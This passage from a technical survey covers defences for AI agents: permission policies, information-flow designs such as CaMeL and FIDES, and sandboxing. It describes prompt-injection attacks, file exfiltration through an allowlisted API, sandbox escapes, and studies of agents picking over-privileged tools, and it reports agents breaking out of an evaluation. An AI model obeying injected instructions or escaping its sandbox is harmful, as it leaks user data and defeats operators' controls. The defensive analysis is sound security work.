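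Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise an expansion. To compare the two, the SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Suppose the old policy lets the support agent refund up to $500 on an order, and a lookup then shows that the kettle cost $38. Lowering the limit to $38 is a narrowing. Lowering the limit and also adding an export tool is an expansion, even though it tightens the refund rule, because the old policy blocked every export.

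Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions cannot expand unless someone approves the change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead an update to relax them. The solver detects the relaxation, but somebody still has to refuse it. In their main benchmark tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The large fall in successful attacks is therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies, but not evidence for the guarantee, because automatic approval disables it.

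Progent also assumes that the user's request is benign, which is not a safe assumption for the support agent. Its requests are emails from strangers, so deriving a policy from an email would let an attacker write the agent's permissions. The retailer would have to rely on what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write by hand and which take priority over any task-specific policy.

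### MiniScope, AgenTRIM and PAuth

MiniScope works with the permissions that services already offer. In OAuth these are called scopes, and a broad scope can include narrower ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how MiniScope uses this ordering and an optimisation that assigns weights to permissions to find the smallest set for a plan. The user then approves that set. The smallest set may not be unique. Google lists the scopes that authorise each method of 517 programming interfaces, and any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough. Suppose the retailer's order lookup accepted either "read all orders" or "read and edit one customer's orders". Neither includes the other, so the "least" privilege would depend on whether the designer considered broad reading worse than narrow editing.

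Before deployment, *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) establishes which tools an agent actually has by searching its code and running prompts designed to trigger each tool. By default it labels a tool high-risk if the tool changes something outside the agent, and low-risk if it only reads. At run time the agent proposes tool calls for each step. If they are all low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If they are all high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, the high-risk calls must wait. A separate model judges each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress.

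This gives the agent a lot of flexibility, but a hijacked agent that proposed only a refund would get the refund tool, and the only remaining barrier would be the judge, which is a probabilistic control. The default labels also fit the support agent badly, because a lookup would count as low-risk even with access to 50,000 records, though an operator can change the labels.

PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, is the most precise of the four. An OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as transferring money, but not its details, such as $100 to Bob. Adding a spending cap isn't enough, because an agent told to pay $100 isn't authorized to pay $499 just because the limit is $500. Under PAuth, the user submits a task, and each service uses its own model to translate the task into the exact call it should receive. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account,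 Chase should receive a request to pay Citi the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and refers a payment of $101 to the user.

After the translation, the check is deterministic. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully, and that each service's model translates it correctly. They expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions for the user, because PAuth does not automatically allow a call that fails to match.

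For the kettle refund, a MiniScope permission to issue refunds would allow $500 as well as $38. Progent could lower the limit to $38 after the lookup, and PAuth could require the refund to match exactly the price that the order system had signed. But PAuth needs every service involved to cooperate, which Progent avoids by sitting between the agent and its tools.

### Who writes the policy

All these methods depend on a person or model knowing what the task requires, and the task can change. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system can either clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is safe but loses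 what the agent has learned, or adapt the old policy while untrusted text is still in the context.

People who write policies by hand tend to grant too many permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions. A model can write a narrower policy for each request, but the request may be too ambiguous to determine one. "Sort out the Patel order" could mean a refund, a replacement or a status update, and there may be two customers called Patel. A generous policy would permit all of these actions, while a strict one might block the action the user wanted. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. They are right that OAuth grants too much authority even when the request is clear, but an operator who derives policies from real requests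 has to solve both problems.

A manipulated request is worse because the model may derive the policy the attacker wants. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a policy faithfully derived from the deceived employee's prompt would have allowed the theft unless a standing rule that no request could override blocked access to the credential file.

A designer can limit the damage by controlling when the policy is written and what the model contributes. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which sets a limit on a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any text from the repository. Hostile text in the files therefore cannot raise the limit, but the limit may also block legitimate actions that the agent finds it needs only after reading the files. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model only extracts facts and the decision follows from fixed rules. For the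 support agent, a model might label an email "damaged item" and extract the order number, and a fixed rule would then allow a lookup and a refund up to the price paid. A manipulative email could still cause the model to apply a false label, but the agent would be allowed only the actions that the rule attaches to that label.

Rules of this kind work best on tools with clear names and separate arguments, which shell and browser agents often lack. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent's shell tool usually takes a single argument, the text of the command. That text can be an entire program, and many different texts have the same effect, so checking the wording reveals little about what the command will do. CapScope recognises some commands that only read or search files. The operating system has to provide most of the limits on other commands.

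A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click may save a document on one page and delete it on another. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider rules about clicks and keystrokes nonsensical. Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which identify the operation whatever the agent clicked. It relies on website developers to explain what the requests mean.

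### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Even a well-enforced policy leaves an agent some choice among the tools it allows. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents make this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also reach emails and files. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

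Six of the 11 models chose a stronger tool over a weaker one in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made this choice much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool at the outset in only five scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, where agents don't always have access to three unnecessarily powerful tools and face a series of errors that pushes them towards using one. But the study gives a practical reason to remove stronger tools when weaker ones are enough. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which agents behaved unsafely in 40% of runs, often by choosing more powerful tools than they needed. A tighter list of permitted tools removed the unsafe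 behaviour, but task success fell by 10%.

The agents may have chosen badly partly because nobody told them how powerful each tool was. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead did not help, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

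On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of a stronger tool until the agent had tried all the weaker ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, in the best case raising the share of scenarios completed without a stronger tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still left almost half the scenarios without a safe completion, and the researchers recommend labels as a complement to enforcement.

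### Elastic least privilege

The October 2026 proposal for elastic least privilege, by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, combines enforced limits on an agent's authority with a visible charge for temporary increases. An agent normally holds a small baseline of authority. Its owner defines an envelope, the most it can hold without a change of policy, and the organisation sets a ceiling, a list of combinations of permissions that no agent may hold in one session. When the agent needs more than its baseline, it takes out a lease, which in the proposal's illustrative settings lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each minute of the lease uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent loses all its extra authority if the budget runs out.

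The cost per minute is

s × (sum of h × w over all leases)

where w is the power of the permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering). The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. A session with one of these has s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The ceiling refuses the third at any price. Giving up a lease does not lower φ, because the agent's context still contains what it has read.

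In one simulated task, an agent repairs faulty code. A lease to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and leases to read and write together cost 12. The agent requests write access only once it has found the fault and returns both leases when it finishes, spending 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In another simulated task, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything, and the budget runs out after it has opened eight repositories. The numbers were chosen to illustrate the model, so the simulations are not evidence that it works. The study of tool labels suggests that agents respond to visible costs, but it didn't include an enforced budget.

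The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but this does not necessarily limit harm. A disclosure can take seconds, so the proposal is to put irreversible powers under the ceiling or require approval for each use. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work.

The ceiling would be a serious problem for the invented support agent, because its job requires the whole forbidden combination of reading email from strangers, opening customer records and sending replies. To keep it running, the retailer would need either an approved exception for each use or a trusted step that cleans the material before passing it to a separate session with fewer powers.

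## Keeping untrusted text from directing privileged actions

Permission limits usually apply to one tool call at a time, so an attacker can steal data using only permitted calls. The invented support agent, in its original form, can look up any of 50,000 records and reply to anyone who writes in. An email could lead it to look up another customer's address and put it in the reply. The lookup and the reply are each part of the agent's ordinary work, but together they leak the address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same gap in sandboxes. If the rules permit any outgoing email, an attacker can still use an injected instruction to send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

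Limits on each call's arguments would stop this theft, because the retailer knows in advance that an email should concern only its sender's orders. A general office assistant is harder to restrict this way, since any document might be relevant and any colleague might be the right recipient.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The third is easy to overlook because an agent that can load an image or display a link can send data out in the web address. In the GitHub attack described earlier, one set of tools provided all three, and the data left through pull requests (proposed changes to code).

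Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers, and Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. Filters and training models to resist injected instructions have not been enough on their own in adaptive tests, so it is safer to limit which capabilities an agent can combine.

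Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Starting a new session clears the context, so hostile text from the old session no longer affects the model. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent could browse the internet first and then open internal systems, if the harness has disabled its external communication.

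The two rules differ mainly in property C. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison points out that his trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers harmful actions. For example, a hijacked support agent that issues undeserved refunds steals no data. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. A refund agent with no access to customer records would be one example, unless the retailer counts the payment system as sensitive under B. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't address.

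The support agent fails both tests. The table compares Meta's options for an email assistant with what they would mean for the retailer.

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | The invented support agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reads only mail from trustworthy senders | Its mail comes from strangers |
| B | Has no sensitive data or systems | It could not look up an order |
| C | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | At a minute each, 400 drafts would take nearly seven hours a day |

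The argument limits described earlier would leave an attacker little to steal, but the agent would still fail the Rule of Two because refunds change state. The retailer's other option is to split the agent into one part that reads emails but cannot act, and another that takes actions without ever seeing the emails.

### Plan-then-execute

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One of the paper's six patterns is plan-then-execute. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe, the model writes a plan before it reads the calendar, with one call to read today's entries and one to email John. The harness then allows only those calls.

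If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the agent can't obey it because the plan includes no such call. The instruction can still change the text of the email to John. The pattern therefore protects the choice of actions (control-flow integrity) but not the data that passes between them.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also recommends applying least privilege to each step. While the agent is calculating a cost, it should have only the calculator, and it should get the email tool only when the plan reaches the email step. The paper acknowledges that a fixed plan is a liability when it is wrong, and discusses agents that can replan. But if the planner reads text written by an attacker, that text can again direct the agent's actions.

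### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, sits between them. To summarise the user's latest email, they work as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
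2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so instructions in either cannot reach it. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

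He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern itself. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without seeing the address.

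### One email through CaMeL

The researchers' remedy was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. The researchers call these labels capabilities, but the labels are attached to pieces of data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are tokens that a program holds.

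Like Progent, CaMeL trusts the user's request, so for the support agent the request has to be the retailer's own standing instruction and not a customer's email. Suppose that instruction is to send a copy of the latest receipt to whatever address the customer gives. The program might look like this, where "customer" is the record that the harness has already matched to the sender:

```
email   = read_email()
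receipt = get_latest_receipt(customer)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the receipt go?", email)
send_email(to=address, body=receipt)
```

A customer asks for her receipt and pastes in a message from a courier. She does not know that the message contains instructions to export the customer list and send the receipt to a stranger.

| Line | What happens | Label on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
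| 1 | The interpreter fetches the email, which the privileged model never sees | Untrusted |
| 2 | The interpreter fetches the receipt | From the order system; readable by staff and this customer |
| 3 | The quarantined model follows the hidden instruction and returns the stranger's address | Untrusted, because it comes from the email |
| 4 | The interpreter checks the call and finds that the recipient is untrusted and may not read the receipt | None, because the call does not run |

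The instruction to export the customer list fails because the program contains no export step and the quarantined model has no tools. The attempt to redirect the receipt reaches line 4, where the policy check stops it before anything is sent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection against an altered file name.

An argument rule usually checks only a value, while CaMeL's policy can also check where the value came from. But the origin does not show what the customer wanted. If she had asked for the receipt at her work address, the policy would have blocked that too, because the address would also have come from the email and would not be on file. CaMeL can ask a person to approve such cases. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approval requests.

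### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, also labels data, but its model chooses each step as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. Each value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. If any part of a combined text is untrusted, the whole text is untrusted. The readers of a combined text are only the people who may read every part, so the sets intersect:

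{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential call can run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A message can go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. At the retailer, only staff and Mrs Patel may read her order, and only staff and Mr Jones may read his. Only staff may read a reply that combines both orders, so the agent can't send it to either customer. The second policy limits where the data can go, but it doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent.

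A simple version of this scheme would make the support agent almost useless, because after it read one email, its whole context would be untrusted and it could take no consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding a value in a variable when it would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The other fields stay visible to the model, which can also query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer because it lets the untrusted text influence the agent by only one bit.

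For the support agent, the question might be whether the email reports a damaged item. The one-bit answer is too short to carry an instruction, but it can trigger a refund, so the retailer would still need the refund limits.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none with the checks on. However, they had labelled all the fields targeted by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. An operator has no list of the fields that attackers will target, and hostile text in a field wrongly labelled as trusted can pass the integrity check.

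It is unclear how widely companies use these designs in production in late 2026. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes changes for business use, such as replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security, but this is not evidence that companies have deployed it. Claude Code depends more on a probabilistic control, an auto mode in which a classifier allows or blocks commands. Willison reports on his weblog that Anthropic has made this mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

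### What still gets through

An attacker can still put false or harmful content in a field that the policy permits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of dual-model agents, finds that an injection cannot add a call to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Suppose an attacker emails the support agent from a customer's forged address. The email could cause the quarantined model to put a fraudulent link in the reply, which the retailer would then send to the customer. The policy would allow both the tool and the recipient, and no private data would leak. FIDES could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't use anything from the email in its reply.

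The agent's choice of steps can also reveal private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer. An injection makes the answer 1 only when a private note is 1, so an observer can work out the note from the branch that runs. FIDES does not prevent this leak, and Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would rule out too many useful tool calls. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. This is probably a minor problem for the support agent, because a day's 400 emails would reveal only 50 bytes if each revealed one yes-or-no answer.

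A more serious difficulty is that some tasks cannot have a fixed plan, because the right actions depend on the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but about 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what FIDES is meant to prevent. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that users often want an agent to adjust its task to what it reads. For instance, an agent summarising a software issue might find that the issue depends on another and summarise both.

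The support agent's plan also depends on its emails, since a complaint might call for a refund, a replacement or a delivery date. But the retailer can list these outcomes in advance, write a branch for each, and let the quarantined model choose one, which CaMeL allows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which of a plan's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one. It also shows that this guarantee can fail when one agent passes untrusted data to another as an instruction.

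An assistant that has to do whatever a document asks has no fixed list of possible outcomes. Label tracking may leave an agent unable to continue once it has read unvetted data, and *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the tracking more flexible. The system checks each call before it runs and each result before it enters the context, and its policies give the agent ways to recover. The paper reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected benchmark runs.

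All these designs give the user's request special trust, so a harmful request can produce a harmful plan. Without a standing rule to protect the credentials, these designs could also have allowed the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Willison also warns that users may paste hostile text into their own requests.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a partial remedy for services whose users may be hostile. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to manipulate it into offering a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes its answer. The message can no longer influence the price in the answer, but it has already influenced the query, so the database tool still needs its own limits.

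## Confining the runtime and its network access

Labels and argument rules apply to a tool call before the harness carries it out. If the call starts a program, they don't limit what the program does next. For example, an agent may have permission to run a software project's tests, which can contain any code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the chip company's red team (employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses), therefore recommends enforcing the main limits in the operating system, where they cover every process that a command starts, including those the harness doesn't detect.

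The strength of this kind of sandbox depends largely on what the program inside still shares with the host, the computer that runs it.

### What each type of isolation leaves shared

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bug in the kernel can give a program control of the whole computer, so the security of a sandbox depends partly on how directly the program inside can reach the kernel.

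A process sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process and has the kernel refuse some of its requests, such as writing outside one folder. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux work this way. They add little delay, but the program still talks to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source isolation tool, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The rules must also be tailored to each program, and a program that depends on a very general system call is hard to restrict.

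A container gives the program its own file system, list of processes and network, so that it appears to have a machine to itself. Containers are convenient for packaging software, but they normally share the host's kernel. According to gVisor, "containers are not a sandbox", because a single vulnerability can be enough to escape from one.

gVisor's own approach is to put a second kernel inside the container. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and reimplements Linux's system calls. When a sandboxed program requests its process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel is not involved. Other requests do lead the Sentry to make system calls of its own, but only from a short list. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The drawback is that programs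 can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks.

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor manages the boundary between the VM and the host. A VM uses more memory and takes longer to start because it has to boot a full kernel.

| Type | What the program has to itself | What it still shares with the host |
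| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | A set of rules on files and network connections | The kernel, and every file the rules leave readable |
| Container | File system, process list and network | The kernel |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The same, plus a kernel that handles its system calls | The host's kernel, for the few calls the Sentry makes |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hypervisor and the software that simulates hardware |

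NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and considers gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker. It says a VM's overhead is often small compared with a model's response time. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes this ranking, arguing that simulating a hardware device can be more complex than handling a system call, and that bugs in the simulation are just as serious. The gVisor project has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right that virtualisation alone does not guarantee security.

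All four types also share the physical processor, which can leak information between programs. More importantly for agents, they share whatever folders and network routes the operator has opened. The same gVisor document warns that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture", since an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service over the network does not need to escape the sandbox.

### Anthropic's three deployments

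Anthropic uses a different type for each of three products, and the choice depended as much on the user as on the model.

Its chat service, claude.ai, can write and run code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Users have nothing to approve, and nothing runs on their computers. This setup makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files. The company still has to protect its servers and keep customers isolated from one another, which is a familiar security problem.

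Claude Code needs access to the files, shell and network of a developer's own machine. Most of its users understand shell commands, so Anthropic at first relied on them to approve any action that wasn't read-only. When users began approving actions without much attention, Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets commands write in the project folder and denies network access by default. The sandbox also reduced permission prompts by 84%.

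Anthropic says the remaining blast radius is the local workspace, but Claude Code's documentation from October 2026 suggests that it is often larger. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools and MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to other tools) run outside it. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. An organisation can change most of this in its settings. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox is insufficient on its own and advises putting the entire Claude Code process inside a boundary.

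Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge a shell command and so shouldn't have to approve one. The first version ran in a VM on the user's computer. The agent could see only two of the computer's folders, the one the user had selected and Claude's own configuration folder, and credentials stayed outside the VM.

The design was secure, but Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start, because the agent's control loop, which calls the model and its tools, was also inside the VM. Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It says this had minimal impact on security because the VM still confines any code the agent runs. That seems right for code, but file tools and web requests now run directly on the user's computer, where the application restricts them with permission checks that have had much less testing than a hypervisor.

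| Deployment | Cost | Reliance on the user | Remaining blast radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai: temporary container on a server | Starting a container; no lasting workspace | None | The container |
| Claude Code: operating-system sandbox | Little delay, but some tools fail inside it | Must understand shell commands | The project folder, and whatever the settings leave open |
| Claude Cowork: local VM | Booting a full VM | Chooses the folder, but judges no commands | The mounted folders and any connected services |

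The third row now describes older installations. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that sessions run on the company's servers by default, each in its own sandbox. The system destroys the sandbox when the session ends. If the agent needs a local file, it sends the request through an application on the user's computer, which opens only the folders the user has connected. This is close to the claude.ai design, with limited access to the user's files added, but the files the agent opens no longer stay on the device.

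### Files that another program will trust

An agent needs some of its host's files, which the operator can make available inside the sandbox by mounting a folder. Cowork offers three mount modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last mode stops an agent from deleting the files in a folder, although the agent can presumably still overwrite them.

The software must also follow any links in a path to find the real location before checking whether that location is inside the permitted folder. Suppose the invented retailer gives an agent a folder of return policies that contains a link to the payroll folder. If the software approves the path before following the link, the agent can read the payroll.

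A less obvious risk of write access is that another program may later run what the agent wrote. NVIDIA treats it as mandatory to block writes outside the workspace and to an agent's configuration files, wherever those files are. Claude Code's sandbox similarly protects the files Claude Code loads its settings from. A command that could edit them could give itself more access the next time Claude Code started.

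*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security, which sells protection for agents, found ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity). In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the two findings about its products. After OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems, Pillar's chief executive, Karliner, argued in SC Media that a security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. That would include the text editor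 that opens an agent's files.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, a project's settings file could define a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup and only then asked whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who had downloaded a stranger's code just to review it could therefore run the stranger's command by opening the project.

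The failure would have happened even if the sandbox and the trust question had been flawless, because the code ran before either applied. Anthropic now waits until the user has accepted the folder before reading a project's configuration, and advises other developers to treat local project files like requests from the internet. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes a similar problem in research by the monitoring company Datadog, where a project's configuration influenced OpenAI's Codex before anyone had typed a prompt.

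### Secrets

A broker that holds credentials outside the agent's environment helps only if no copies remain inside, but they often do. Developers commonly supply passwords and keys as environment variables, which every program started in that environment inherits. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes this as reasonable when a container runs only the developer's own code, but an agent that can execute commands can print the variables. The red team also found credentials in configuration files, code repositories and the saved history of typed commands.

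Claude Code can keep such variables without exposing them. A sandboxed command sees a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces it with the real credential when the request leaves for an approved host. This protects only the credentials that someone has listed. If the operator doesn't specify which hosts should receive a credential, the proxy will supply it to every approved host, which weakens the protection.

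Secrets also build up over time. A sandbox that runs for months may hold cached logins and source code from finished projects, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach all of it. NVIDIA recommends creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding the environment on a schedule, for example weekly for a VM.

### What an approved destination allows

Egress control limits where an environment can send data. The safest form is default deny, with an allowlist of the destinations the task needs. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy on the same computer, which checks the requested hostname against the allowlist. This breaks some legitimate tools, including most database programs, which can't use the proxy and so can't connect even to an approved host.

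By default, the proxy uses the host name supplied by the program to decide whether to allow a connection, and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. A company that needs a stronger guarantee has to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Data can also leak through a correct allowlist. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) drew attention to under the same title. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. Hidden instructions in one of the user's files led the agent to upload other files to that address, into the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because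 the destination was on the list. Anthropic presents this as a risk that it missed, whereas PromptArmor says that the underlying flaw was already known and unresolved when Cowork came out.

Anthropic now regards each entry in a network allowlist as granting access to every function that anyone can reach at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Its documentation gives the code-hosting site GitHub as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. The operator may have added GitHub so that an agent could download software, but the site also accepts uploads. A reviewer should therefore consider what a stranger with an account at each allowed destination could receive there.

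Anthropic fixed this by checking whose request it was as well as where it was going. A second proxy now passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, and rejects any other key. Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A program that gained full control of the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy. For the newer cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces the allowlist at a proxy outside the sandbox, which code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass.

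### Isolation from the customer's own security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for signs of an intrusion. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside the VM that confined the agent, which looked like a single opaque process from the host. Moving an agent into a stronger sandbox could therefore leave a company with less warning of trouble.

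Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that these did not amount to live monitoring. By October 2026, customers could stream Cowork's events into their own monitoring tools, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. EDR software still can't inspect the local VM, and it can't observe cloud sessions at all. The event stream helps, but it relies on the product to record its own activity, whereas EDR observes a computer independently.

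### Custom and mature components

Anthropic concludes from these incidents that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. Its hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor had all survived years of attacks before anyone used them for agents, and they held in these incidents, while the code around them failed.

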